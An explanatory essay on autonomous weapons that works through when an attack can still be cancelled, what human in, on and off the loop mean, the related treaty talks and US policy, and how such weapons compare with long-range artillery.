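# When an autonomous attack can no longer be cancelled, and what human in, on and off the loop means

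## How an attack proceeds and where a person can intervene

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. It can look like anything and need not use artificial intelligence. Guns that automatically fire at missiles approaching a ship meet this definition and have been in service since the 1970s. A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon if its crew choose the target and fire the missile. The operator of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when or where, as the Turkish news outlet Anews explained in its coverage of the treaty talks on these weapons.

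Those talks have run for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. The treaty's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE) adopted its latest report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript. The report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, as the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch noted in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). This requirement does not settle when during an attack a person must exercise that control and judgement. A person can change the outcome only up to the point of no return, the last moment when an order to cancel can still prevent the weapon's effect.

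### One attack, step by step

An unmanned aircraft carrying guided missiles might be sent to destroy rocket launchers in a rural district while sending video to an operator at a ground station. The UK Ministry of Defence described nearly the same mission in a 2011 doctrine note. *Killer Robots* (2013), by Article 36, a British organisation that works on the control of weapons, quotes that description at length.

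An attack starts when a sensor picks up an object, such as a warm engine under some trees. A person can find the object by watching the video, but people tire and can attend to only a few screens. Software can scan every frame from several sensors for hours. In both cases, people have already influenced what is found by choosing the district, the hours and the sensors.

To identify what kind of thing an object is, software compares its outline or heat pattern with stored examples and returns a match with a level of confidence. A person can make the same comparison by eye, more slowly, and can add context that the stored examples lack. For example, they might know that a vehicle is a wreck from yesterday's strike or a farm truck carrying pipes.

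Target selection determines which particular object or person the weapon will attack. It differs from identification when, for example, an aircraft has three launchers in view but only two missiles. A person can then choose a launcher, or software can rank them by a rule and take the top of the list. Diplomats have found the boundary between these steps hard to draw. The GGE chair's earlier draft characterised autonomous weapons by two functions, selecting and engaging, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* described the choice of functions as one of the most debated issues of the week. By December 2025 the group's *Rolling text* (2025) had three functions, "identify, select, and engage", and the report of September 2026 kept all three. The extra verb could matter a good deal, because a literal reading would exclude a weapon for which a person does the identifying, even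 if the weapon then selects among the identified objects and fires by itself.

A UN transcript contains a clarification of the GGE's wording on how narrowly people must describe a target before they, and not the machine, have selected it. If the people planning an attack have themselves determined a group of targets, such as a particular formation, that is a "specific group of targets". If they set only a class of targets and the system determines what to attack within it, the weapon still counts as autonomous. In the imagined mission, "the two launchers parked behind that barn" would be a specific group, while "rocket launchers in this district" would be a class.

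Deciding to attack is a separate step from identifying and selecting a target. A person may hold back from attacking a correctly identified and selected launcher because a bus is passing. Software decides only in the limited sense that it checks conditions people wrote beforehand (the match exceeds a threshold, the object lies inside the boundary, no friendly unit is near) and proceeds if they all hold. The bus won't stop the attack unless one of those conditions covers it. The engagement, meaning the use of force against a selected target, runs from this decision to the weapon's effect.

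An operator can launch the missile by pressing a switch, or a computer can send the same signal. During the flight, the machine takes over most of the work. In terminal guidance, when the missile steers itself onto its target in the last part of its flight, its sensor and computer make corrections faster than any person could. Weapons have long worked this way, mostly without controversy. Writing in Just Security, researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, described a fighter pilot who fires at an enemy beyond visual range. The pilot has seconds to decide, relies wholly on sensors and processors for information, and leaves the guidance to computers, but the researchers still regarded the pilot as being in control. A person can cancel the attack during the flight if an order can reach the missile and the missile can carry it out, for instance by turning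 away into empty ground.

Then the warhead detonates. Neither a person nor a machine can change its effect, but a person can assess the damage and hold back the next missile.

### The point of no return and the moments people confuse with it

Suppose that the missile flies for twenty seconds and can be turned away until three seconds before impact. The point of no return then comes seventeen seconds after launch. The cancellation window is the time between the moment the operator can see that something is wrong and the point of no return. If a bus pulls up beside the launcher ten seconds into the flight, the window is seven seconds. If the missile has no radio receiver, the point of no return is the launch itself, and the operator can see the bus arrive but cannot cancel the attack. For a real weapon, the calculation depends on speed, distance, the link and human reaction time.

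Activation is the human act after which a weapon may search for, select or attack targets. An operator might activate an aircraft at dawn, and it might find no target until noon. While the link works, the operator can recall the aircraft, so it can still be possible to cancel the attack hours after activation. Activation is the point of no return only for a weapon that nobody can reach once it is switched on and released.

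A bullet or an unguided shell cannot be called back, so people most often treat launch as the point of no return. A loitering munition is a flying weapon that waits over an area until a target is found and then dives into it. Because the target is found, identified and selected after launch, an operator with a working link may be able to call off the attack for most of the flight, and the point of no return may come only in the final dive. Heather Roff, a researcher who helped to develop the idea of meaningful human control, wrote in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion* that "once released a weapon is not in physical control", and that this holds from slings to nuclear weapons. That is fair as a remark about physical control, but an operator may still be able to cancel an attack after release by sending the weapon an order.

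Target selection, too, can come long before the point of no return or just before it. The aircraft may mark a launcher and then circle for ten minutes while the operator thinks, or it may mark the launcher and fire within the same second. The machine has chosen the target in both cases, but the choice itself does not make the attack irreversible.

### In, on and off the loop

The usual terms for a person's position in an attack come from control engineering, where a loop is a repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. *Losing Humanity*, a report by Bonnie Docherty that Human Rights Watch (2012) released with a call for a ban in advance on fully autonomous weapons, is an early source that applies these terms to weapons. It distinguishes three degrees of human control. With a human in the loop, the weapon acts only when a person triggers it. With a human on the loop, a person supervises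 the weapon and can abort or override its actions. With a human out of the loop, the weapon acts without any human action. Many writers now use "off the loop" to mean the same as "out of the loop".

The imagined aircraft can run in all three modes with the same airframe, sensors and missiles. With a human in the loop, it attacks a target only after a person approves that attack. When it finds a launcher, it puts a box around it on the operator's screen and waits, and it does not attack if the operator does not respond.

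In the aircraft's second mode, with a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The box appears, perhaps with a countdown, and the missile launches unless the operator presses a button, whereas in the first mode the operator's failure to respond prevented the attack.

When a human is off the loop, the aircraft selects and attacks targets without anyone able or required to intervene. It may have no link to an operator, or nobody may be watching. People have still set the district, the hours and the type of target. In 2013 Article 36 accepted that nobody envisages a weapon for which humans set no parameters, but argued that parameters alone are not enough. In June 2026 a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry told *New Scientist* that drones of this kind had killed soldiers two years earlier, but this remains unproven.

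The modes differ little in engineering terms. In its 2011 note, the UK ministry described an aircraft that reports contacts to a supervisor and remarked that letting it fire based on its own sensor data would be "only a small technical step". Under the definition given above, the aircraft becomes an autonomous weapon as soon as it leaves the first mode, whether or not anyone is watching. In its directive on the subject, the United States also counts weapons with a supervising operator as autonomous.

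The labels describe who must approve an attack and who may veto it, but not when it can no longer be cancelled. If the aircraft's missiles have no receivers and a human is in the loop, the operator must approve the launch but cannot stop the attack during the twenty seconds that follow. If the missiles can receive orders and a human is on the loop, the attack needs no approval, but the operator can stop it until the seventeenth second. The operator in the loop seems to have more control but has less power to cancel, which is one reason critics doubt that the labels describe real control.

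### Three rules of law, and a phrase

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to all of these modes. Three of its rules directly concern the decision to attack.

Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. In the imagined mission, this rule protects the farm truck.

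Even when the target is lawful, proportionality forbids an attack if the attackers expect it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the military advantage they anticipate. No formula determines when harm becomes excessive, and the organisation Article 36 argued that deciding this takes a moral judgement.

Precautions are the steps that attackers must take, as far as feasible, to protect civilians. They include checking that the target is what it seems, choosing a means and time of attack that will do less harm, and calling the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful.

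The UK ministry thought the aircraft could, in principle, satisfy these rules in its third mode. It wrote in 2011 that such an attack would be "entirely legal" if the controlling system could be shown to assess the legal principles appropriately. It expected distinction and proportionality to be particularly hard for a machine, but thought that sufficient artificial intelligence would probably arrive in less than fifteen years. Article 36 objected that this treats the rules as problems with a solution. In its view, the rules draw their force from people who are free to break them and choose to comply, so handing the judgement to a machine would change the nature of the law. Better recognition software partly addresses the ministry's worry but does not answer this objection. Roff drew a third position from the US Law of War Manual, that the duties of distinction and proportionality fall on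 persons and never on weapons. On this view, the people who used the aircraft must have met their duties, and they might have done so before it took off.

Richard Moyes, the head of Article 36, coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, according to Roff. The organisation's paper *Killer Robots*, published that April, proposed such control over individual attacks as a new standard and set out its minimum requirements. Operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, why an object has been suggested as a target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. One attack could include several target objects, but Article 36 held that control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out multiple attacks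 that each need fresh consideration.

UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research, observed that people were using the phrase "meaningful human control" without the words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether they wanted control over the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. Roff recalls that Moyes privately called it a "political concept", meant to bring states to the negotiating table. The idea that people must have real and not merely nominal control over the use of force has broad support, but there is still little agreement on what that takes.

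Article 36's list does not expressly require that anyone be able to cancel an attack under way. Nor does the list that researchers at the Center for a New American Security later proposed, which covers informed and conscious decisions, enough information to judge lawfulness, and proper design, testing and training. Article 36 left its list open to additions, and in its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (November 2013), it asked at what point human control over a weapon ceases to be meaningful. For the aircraft over the rural district, with a launcher marked and a missile ready, the narrower dispute is whether a person must still be able to stop the attack after the machine has chosen its target.

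## How the last moment to cancel is determined

The missile in the imagined attack on the launchers could turn away until three seconds before impact, but only because it had a working radio link and room to steer. The point of no return comes earlier if the weapon cannot receive or carry out an order to cancel, if its link fails, if it gets too close to its target to turn away, or if its design or its users' rules prevent cancellation. Whichever of these happens first determines the last moment to cancel.

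### Four limits

People can cancel an attack after launch only if the weapon can receive the order and act on it, for example by steering to empty ground, climbing away or making its warhead safe. An unguided rocket has no receiver and can't change course, so it can't be called off once launched. A bomb with a radio can't be called off after release either if it has no way to disarm itself or glide clear of a village.

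A weapon can act on an order to cancel only if the order reaches it. Distance and hills weaken or block radio signals, a satellite relay adds delay, and an enemy can jam the frequency. A low-flying drone may drop behind trees or buildings as it nears its target, so the link can fail in the last few hundred metres without any enemy action. The arms manufacturer BAE Systems tells customers that weapons must now be able to carry out their missions with limited communication in flight.

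Near the end of the flight, even a perfect communications link no longer helps, because a fast weapon travels far while it changes course and making a warhead safe takes time. BAE Systems argues that human decisions and communications are too slow for the few seconds of terminal homing, and that full autonomy, which removes the technical need for a person in or on the loop, therefore makes sense. The company makes guided munitions and has an interest in that conclusion. Its premise supports only the narrower conclusion that nobody can usefully intervene in the last seconds, but somebody might still be able to intervene in the half-minute before.

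Designers and commanders can also rule out cancelling while it is still physically possible. Software might ignore new orders once the final dive has begun, so that an enemy cannot hijack the weapon with a false signal. A commander might forbid operators to turn a weapon away below a certain height because it could come down on friendly troops.

### The formula and three cases

Count time in seconds from target selection. Let *T* be the time of the effect, *L* the time at which the link fails, *s* the time it takes to send an order to the weapon, and *d* the time the weapon needs to divert or disarm. The order must arrive before the link fails, and it must arrive early enough for the weapon to act on it before the effect. The point of no return is therefore the smaller of two numbers:

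$$\text{point of no return} = \min(T - s - d,\; L - s)$$

The time to divert appears only in the first number because a weapon that has received the order can carry it out alone. If an operator had to steer it away by hand, the link would have to last through the whole manoeuvre, and the second number would be *L* − *s* − *d*. For a weapon that has no receiver, or that can neither divert nor disarm, *L* is the moment of launch. A software cut-off has the same effect as losing the link early. In the field, an operator may not know *L* until the picture freezes. This is simplified arithmetic, not a military standard.

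The three cases below are illustrative arithmetic, with round numbers that describe no particular weapon.

(a) A drone selects a target 1,000 m away and flies towards it at 25 m/s, so *T* is 40 seconds. It loses its link to the operator after 24 seconds, when it is 400 m from the target. An order takes one second to arrive, and the drone needs three seconds to turn away. The operator must send the order by 40 − 1 − 3 = 36 seconds to leave the drone time to turn, and by 24 − 1 = 23 seconds for it to arrive before the link is lost. The earlier time is the limit, so the operator cannot cancel the attack in the last 17 seconds of the flight.

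A longer-lasting link would help this operator, up to a point. If it lasted until the drone was 75 m from the target, the distance it covers in three seconds of turning, both numbers would be 36 seconds. A link that lasted until impact would give the operator no more time than that. If the link were slower, and the order took five seconds to arrive instead of one, the limit would fall from 23 seconds to 19.

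(b) A ship has an automatic gun, and a supervisor can veto its fire. The ship's radar detects a missile 9 km away, approaching at 300 m/s, and the gun must fire on it by the time it is 2 km away. The missile covers the 7 km in between in about 23 seconds, so identification and any veto must happen in that time. Nobody can recall the gun's rounds, so a veto has to reach the gun before it fires. If the software takes eight seconds to classify the object, the supervisor has about 15 seconds left to judge whether it is really an airliner. Holding fire to gain more time is dangerous here, because the missile would hit the ship about seven seconds after the deadline.

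An unguided shell has no receiver, so it cannot be cancelled once it is fired, however long it then spends in the air. An observer who sees a bus turn into the target area a second after firing can call off the next shell but cannot stop the one already in flight.

In the ship's case, a missile travelling at five times the speed of sound, roughly 1,700 m/s, would cover the same 7 km in about four seconds. Cowen and Williams (2021) discussed such hypersonic weapons in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* Writing for a defence contractor, they favoured "management by consent", in which the machine waits for a person to agree, over "management by exception", in which it proceeds unless a person objects. They thought that consent keeps people mentally engaged. But they did not apply this preference to situations in which almost no time remains, and hypersonic attacks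 are likely to produce many such situations.

### What the supervisor needs

Human-on-the-loop control is real only if the supervisor can notice a problem and decide to act before the point of no return. Suppose an ambulance enters the picture 15 seconds after the drone in case (a) selects its target. The operator then has eight seconds to cancel, or seven if the video arrives one second late. Whether seven seconds is enough for a real operator has to be measured. If the ambulance arrives at 25 seconds, it is too late to cancel, although the drone is still 375 m away. The operator will probably not see the ambulance, because the video is usually lost along with the link.

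Definitions of "on the loop" tend to leave out the last moment to cancel. *Warfare* (2026) describes the human in an on-the-loop system as "always able to intervene". For the drone, that is true for only 23 of the 40 seconds. One of the paper's examples is a self-aiming rifle that decides when to shoot after a person has selected the target, and the person can no longer intervene once it fires. Cowen and Williams use "on the loop" for a person who controls only the planning of what the machine will do, and they reserve full control to start or stop it for a person in the loop. A person described as "on the loop" may therefore be unable to stop the weapon at all.

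### Whether the machine selects before or after the last chance

The limit can be negative because time is counted from target selection. If the same drone loses its link ten seconds before it selects a target, *L* is −10 and the limit is −11. The operator could have recalled the drone until then, but could not have rejected the target, because the drone had not yet chosen it.

A veto can be impossible even when the radio works perfectly and the operator is watching. If the drone selects a target only 75 m away, *T* is three seconds and *T* − *s* − *d* is −1 second, so nobody can veto the choice. At this speed and with these delays, the same is true of any selection made within 100 m of the target.

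When the number is positive and the window is long enough, a person can judge an individual object in its surroundings, such as a truck on a particular road with people next to it. When the number is negative, a person can judge only the type of target, the area and the hours of the search. A weapon with a working recall function may therefore still not let anyone decide which particular object it hits.

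The order also separates weapons that have the same point of no return. Suppose two operators fire homing missiles that nobody can recall after launch. One sees a particular group of tanks and fires at it. The other fires into a valley where the missile will look for any tank. Only the first operator knew what the attack was aimed at when the last chance to cancel passed. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) bases its main distinction on this difference. It classes a weapon as semi-autonomous, rather than autonomous, if the weapon is meant to engage only targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, whether or not anyone can recall it after launch.

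Missiles that lock on after launch are hard to classify. The operator might select a group of tanks, but the missile's seeker switches on only near their expected position and homes in on what it finds there. The Department of Defense still counts such a missile as semi-autonomous, provided that tactics and procedures "maximize the probability" that only the chosen targets are within the seeker's view when it switches on. The operator's selection is therefore partly a prediction about what will be there. If the tanks leave during the flight and a column of lorries takes their place, the missile may home in on a lorry that nobody chose, when it is too late to cancel the attack. The accuracy of the prediction depends on how long the missile flies, how fast the targets move and what else is nearby, so the same missile could reasonably be called semi-autonomous in an empty desert but not on a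 busy road.

### Design choices that move the limit

A wave-off is an order to break off an attack and keep flying. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, catalogued 24 loitering munitions that at least 16 states have acquired between them. Manufacturers and other public sources present most of these models as requiring an operator to authorise each strike, with a two-way datalink and an "abort/wave-off" capability in case conditions change. Bode and Watts contrast these with the Israeli Harpy, which is designed to attack air defences and which many writers class as an autonomous weapon. They note that it is still unclear whether anyone has fielded the Harpy in an autonomous mode.

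A weapon advertised as having a wave-off is supposed to have a receiver and a way to divert, but this doesn't show how late the order to call off the attack can arrive. Bode and Watts warn that gaps in public data limit what outsiders can conclude about the quality of control, and that control over particular attacks may be more nominal than meaningful.

Self-destruction can take effect sooner than a turn, since a warhead may be able to explode in the air before the airframe could steer clear. But it destroys the weapon and drops fragments, which might influence when operators use it. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026), a paper on automation in general and not on weapons, observes that people tend to let a process run rather than use an emergency stop that causes an expensive interruption and a slow restart. The paper proposes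 adding a button that interrupts the process only temporarily. A wave-off resembles that button. If weapon crews behave like other users of automation, they would wave off an attack on a mere suspicion but wait for certainty before destroying the weapon, which would use up the time left to cancel. This is an inference from other kinds of machines, and crews under fire may well behave differently.

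Time-outs work without a link to the operator. Under the directive, testing and training must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a period, an area and other constraints that match the intentions of its commander and operator. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get new input from an operator before it continues. The 2012 version of the directive limited only the time. Paul Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, noted that the 2023 version added the area and left room for other constraints, but also replaced "ensure" with "provide sufficient confidence", which is a softer requirement.

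A time-out limits how long the weapon can keep searching for targets after the operator's last chance to cancel, but it does not give the operator a later chance. If a drone loses its link at noon and must stop searching at ten past, it cannot attack a vehicle that drives into the area at one o'clock, but it can still make a mistake at five past.

In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) distinguish control that people build into a weapon's design from direct control by an operator. They read the 2012 rule, to terminate or seek input, as a classic case of direct control. That seems right only for the requirement to seek input, which depends on an operator. A weapon that ends the engagement when a time limit expires is carrying out a decision that people made beforehand, and there may be no operator in contact with it.

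With renewed authorisation, losing the link can cancel an attack instead of making it impossible to cancel. Suppose, again for illustration, that the drone in case (a) continues only while it holds an approval less than two seconds old. If the link fails at 24 seconds, the last approval expires by 26 seconds. The drone is then 350 m from its target, with 14 seconds left to make a turn that takes three, so the attack is cancelled. However, an enemy can also cancel the attack by jamming the link, which gives armed forces a strong reason to prefer weapons that carry on without a link.

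Designers can also give the supervisor more time to cancel, without moving the point of no return, by helping them see trouble sooner. Cowen and Williams describe an unmanned boat with seaweed round its propeller. The automation raises the engine power to hold the boat's speed, and everything looks normal until it suddenly fails. They suggest that the machine report that it is compensating, and how fast the problem is growing, while there is still time to act.

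The Department of Defense comes close to a timing rule in its definition of an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. Such a weapon must be designed so that operators can intervene and terminate engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The definition does not require that they be able to stop every attack. The ship's gun could arguably meet it even if a supervisor were too late to save one misidentified aircraft but in time to save the next, depending on how much damage counts as unacceptable. The directive also exempts supervised weapons from its special senior review when they defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks and engage only equipment, not people. The exemption makes military sense because these defences must act quickly, but it removes the most demanding check in the situations where supervisors have the least time to object.

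American policy is also changing. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story from June 2026, reported that revised targeting doctrine envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" in place of systems where humans initiate them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. A presidential memorandum that month gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the same story. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the directive's definitions without replacing them. If machines start more attacks, the supervisor's ability to cancel them will matter more, and so will the last moment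 at which the supervisor can do so.

The international draft is less specific about timing. In its rolling text of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS (lethal autonomous weapon systems) provisionally agreed that states should make sure that people can deactivate these weapons "in a timely manner", "and/or" that the weapons can destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. Because of the "and/or", a weapon with a self-destruct timer and no receiver would seem to comply, as would one with a radio and no timer, although only the radio lets a person react to something unexpected. The text does not specify whether "timely" is measured against the effect, the loss of the link or the first sign of trouble. It also recommends limits on the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, which would restrict what a weapon can do after the last chance to cancel.

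According to a UN transcript, Türkiye stated for the record in September 2026 that the group's references to control should not be read as requiring constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. None of the wording binds states yet. The November 2026 Review Conference gave the group two more years to develop an instrument, as News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported.

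### An attempt to score the ability to abort

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, a preprint by Nayak, Malik and colleagues (October 2026), tries to quantify some of these properties. It covers only cyber weapons, meaning software that chooses which computer systems to attack and how, without a person approving each attack. It scores each weapon from 0 to 1 on five dimensions. "Override" is 0 if there is no way to abort, 0.5 if aborting depends on a channel that may be unavailable, and 1 if a designated operator can abort at any time. "Time" measures the interval between an action becoming observable and becoming irreversible, which is very nearly the cancellation window. It is 0 if the two moments coincide and 1 if they are hours or more apart. The other dimensions cover how well the state that deploys the weapon understands it, can predict it and can audit it afterwards.

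The total is a weighted sum in which Override counts for 0.30 and Time for 0.10. The five authors chose the weights themselves, call them illustrative, and say they have not fitted them to data.

Across eleven operations that governments or security companies have attributed to states, the highest Override score is 0.61, for Volt Typhoon, a long Chinese intrusion into American infrastructure that could be aborted only through a classified command channel. Stuxnet, the worm that attacked Iranian uranium centrifuges, gets 0.29 for Override and 0.35 for Time. Some of the scores are hard to follow. NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukraine to 65 countries, also gets 0.29 for Override, although the scale gives 0 where no abort path exists and the preprint says NotPetya had no built-in abort. Three separate runs of a language model agreed closely when applying the scale, but this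 is weak evidence that the scores are right because all three used the same model. They agreed least on Time.

A more serious problem with adding up the scores is that a weapon nobody can abort, but that is perfect in every other respect, would still get 0.70 out of 1. In the timing formula, a weapon without a receiver cannot be cancelled, however long its flight. Nayak and colleagues calculate that a system with only 0.60 for Override and full marks elsewhere would reach 0.88, just above the 0.875 minimum they set for one kind of mixed civilian and military target, so they also require a separate check of each dimension. Even separate checks can mislead if nobody compares Override with Time, because an operator needs both a working channel and enough warning to use it.

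## How autonomous weapons compare with long-range artillery

An ordinary artillery shell has no receiver, so in the timing formula its point of no return is the moment the gun fires. Armies have accepted this for centuries, and many people who defend autonomous weapons, or doubt that they pose a new problem, begin their argument with that acceptance.

### The argument from artillery

When a gun crew shells a crossroads 12 km away, they cannot see the target from the gun, and no order can stop a shell once it is fired. Few people would say that the crew have lost control of their weapon, or that the shell is unlawful by nature. The crew and their commanders must satisfy the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions before firing. If that is enough for a shell, an autonomous weapon is not unlawful merely because its attack cannot be cancelled. A ban on all weapons that cannot be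 recalled would also outlaw bullets, unguided bombs and most of the world's artillery.

Scharre and Horowitz (2015) gave the history behind this argument in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. They wrote that "fire and forget", meaning that nobody can control the weapon after launch, has been normal since the sling and stone, and that communications links have only recently let people abort or redirect a projectile in flight. They added that people have attacked places they could not see since at least the invention of the catapult. But they used this history to defend guided weapons fired at targets a person has chosen, and they put weapons that search a wide area for their own targets in a separate category.

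In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), a former US Navy fighter pilot who became a professor of robotics took the argument further. The professor argued that some existing offensive autonomous weapons can already reliably hit fixed, well-mapped targets with nobody controlling them in real time, and that a ban on weapons beyond meaningful human control would cover these weapons too.

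*Autonomous control is human control* (2018), a guest post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gave a more philosophical reason for treating the two kinds of weapon alike. It held that people make the decisions in both cases, either during the attack or, with an autonomous weapon, beforehand by writing a decision process into software. The post, which does not state the ICRC's own position, added that attackers may sometimes be able to rely on an autonomous weapon itself to meet their duty to cancel an attack when circumstances change, which they could not do with an ordinary shell.

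### What can change while a shell is in the air

A shell fired at long range may be in the air for half a minute to more than a minute. In GH_Lieste's forum thread *artillery v terminal* (2008), on the website of a tank simulator, a user quoted from a 1983 copy of an American firing table. A standard 155 mm high-explosive shell takes 37.4 seconds to reach a target 12 km away if the crew raise the barrel about 25 degrees. If they raise it about 63 degrees, the shell follows a much higher path and takes 76.2 seconds. A forum post is a weak source, but the shorter time fits the speeds that the user gave for the same shot. It implies an average of about 320 m/s over the ground, which is between the shell's horizontal speed at the muzzle (about 515 m/s) and at impact (about 250 m/s). The user added that crews avoid the higher path where they can, partly because the wind has longer to push the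 shell off course.

Rockets can fly much further. Lockheed Martin's *TSM Fast Facts HIMARS* lists ranges of 70 km for the HIMARS launcher's standard guided rocket and at least 499 km for its longest-range missile. At an average speed of 700 m/s, a round number assumed for illustration, the rocket's flight would last 100 seconds and the missile's about 12 minutes.

On the high shot, the shell takes roughly 75 seconds to land. In that time, a person walking at 1.4 m/s covers about 105 m and a car travelling at 15 m/s covers about 1,125 m. Anyone within 105 m of the crossroads when the gun fires, or in a car within about a kilometre by road, could therefore be there when the shell lands. An observer who sees an empty crossroads at the moment of firing can't be sure it will still be empty on impact.

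An autonomous weapon that searches for two hours without a communications link cannot be recalled for 7,200 seconds, 96 times as long as the 75 seconds in the artillery example. In that time the walker could cover 10 km and the car 108 km. The area from which a walker could reach a given spot grows with the square of the time, from about 0.035 km² to about 320 km².

Longer searches also make it much more likely that civilians will turn up at all. Suppose that civilian vehicles pass a certain spot at random, on average once every 30 minutes. The chance that at least one passes within *t* minutes is

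$$1 - e^{-t/30}$$

This comes to about 4 per cent for 75 seconds and 98 per cent for two hours. A gunner who has checked the road might reasonably call it bad luck if a bus arrives during the flight, but a commander who launches a two-hour search has to assume that buses will pass through. The weapon won't necessarily attack them, since it attacks only what its software accepts as a target.

Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argued that control over any projectile depends on how long a decision takes to have its consequences and on what uncertain events could affect the outcome in between. An expert archer senses the changing wind and shoots during a lull, while a novice aiming at the same bullseye shoots rashly. Neither can redirect the arrow after releasing it, but only the expert has meaningful control, because they have accounted for what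 might happen to it on the way.

According to Devitt, for most of the history of weapons that work at a distance, people have accepted harm caused by changes in the scene after firing as terrible but not immoral, because those who fired had acted to the best of their ability and knowledge. This excuse depends on the harm having been hard to foresee. It is fairly strong for a gunner when a child runs into an empty street after the shell is fired, but much weaker for a commander who sends a weapon to search a town for two hours, because anyone planning such a search should expect children to appear.

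A shell, however, lands even if someone has walked into the target area since it was fired, whereas an autonomous weapon scans the scene again just before the attack and has a chance to break off, using information that is perhaps a second old. Devitt asked whether it would be moral for a projectile to abort its mission by itself if a child walked into the target building, and thought that preventing such harm seems just. The people who launch an autonomous weapon may know far less about the scene than a gunner does. Whether the weapon's chance to break off makes up for this depends on whether its software can recognise a child, and on whether its designers programmed it to turn away when it does.

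### Who chose the target, and what they could predict

How long a weapon is beyond recall does not neatly separate autonomous weapons from others. As Scharre and Horowitz noted, a cruise missile may fly for several hours, and the people who launched it may have no current picture of the target just before impact. They decide to launch based on what the target is and how likely an attack there is to harm civilians. This is often reasonable for a bridge, because it will still be there in three hours and its traffic follows a pattern, but it would be a poor basis for attacking a lorry, which may have moved by then.

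The choice of target distinguishes the weapons better, as it did for the operators who fired at a group of tanks and into a valley. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023), a paper on protecting medical units in autonomous warfare, draws this contrast between fully autonomous weapons and conventional artillery, where a person consciously decides at a defined moment to engage a target.

People who choose a particular target can still choose wrongly. In May 1999 the US Air Force hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with a GPS-guided bomb and killed three journalists, because planners had supplied the wrong coordinates for a warehouse. The professor in Technology and Society used this case to show that human planning fails too, but observed that the line of accountability was quite clear. A colleague can check the choice of a particular target before launch, and investigators can trace it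 afterwards. If people choose only a type of target and an area, the colleague can check only that rule, because nobody has chosen an individual target.

Gunners also know roughly where their shells will land. Wind, air density and small differences between propellant charges scatter shells around the aim point, but crews can calculate the spread in advance, and an observer can correct the next shot. Suppose nearly all of a battery's shells land within 100 m of the crossroads, an area of about 0.03 km². A drone searching a square of 10 km by 10 km may strike anywhere in 100 km², more than 3,000 times that area. The drone will hit only one point in the square and may do far less damage than the battery, but its commander has to consider civilians across a much larger area than the battery's commander does.

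Artillery doesn't always pass this test either. In the First World War, Germany's Paris Gun could fire a shell 120 km, but only about half of its 367 shells landed inside Paris. Anyone who defends an autonomous weapon by comparing it with artillery needs to specify which artillery and how the crew used it.

People disagree more about whether an autonomous weapon's behavior can be predicted. Federico Borsari, of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), argues that even the Israeli Harpy behaves predictably. It can search for radars for up to nine hours, 432 times as long as the 75-second shell flight, but it attacks only within an area and a band of radio frequencies that a person chose beforehand. Borsari likens this predictability to that of simpler automatic weapons, such as mines and shells with proximity fuzes, which burst when they sense something nearby.

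This is persuasive about the Harpy's rule, but a person can know exactly what will trigger an attack without knowing what the weapon will hit. That depends on which radars people switch on during the nine hours and where they have parked them. A mobile radar beside a hospital would fit the rule as well as one in an empty field. Borsari accepts that there could still be a risk of collateral damage. A gunner firing at a crossroads also can't be sure who will be there, but does know the location of the target.

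The errors are also distributed differently. A shell that misses usually lands fairly near its aim point, and larger misses are rarer. A recognition mistake can happen anywhere in the search area where there is a confusing object. The article in Technology and Society illustrated such mistakes with a deep-learning program that misidentified a school bus, a scooter and a fire engine in unusual poses. Recognition software has improved a good deal since 2019. Better software makes these mistakes rarer, but it does not confine them to the area around a chosen point, as a firing table roughly does for shells.

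### Weapons with features of both

The Swedish-French BONUS and the German SMArt 155 are artillery shells that each release two smaller munitions over the target area. As each munition descends, its sensors scan the ground. If they detect an armoured vehicle, the munition fires a metal slug down through the vehicle's roof. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) describes similar American submunitions, which have sensors, a device that steadies and slows the fall, and a warhead that can defeat armour. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) counts these "sensor-fuzed" weapons among those that already have autonomous functions for engaging targets.

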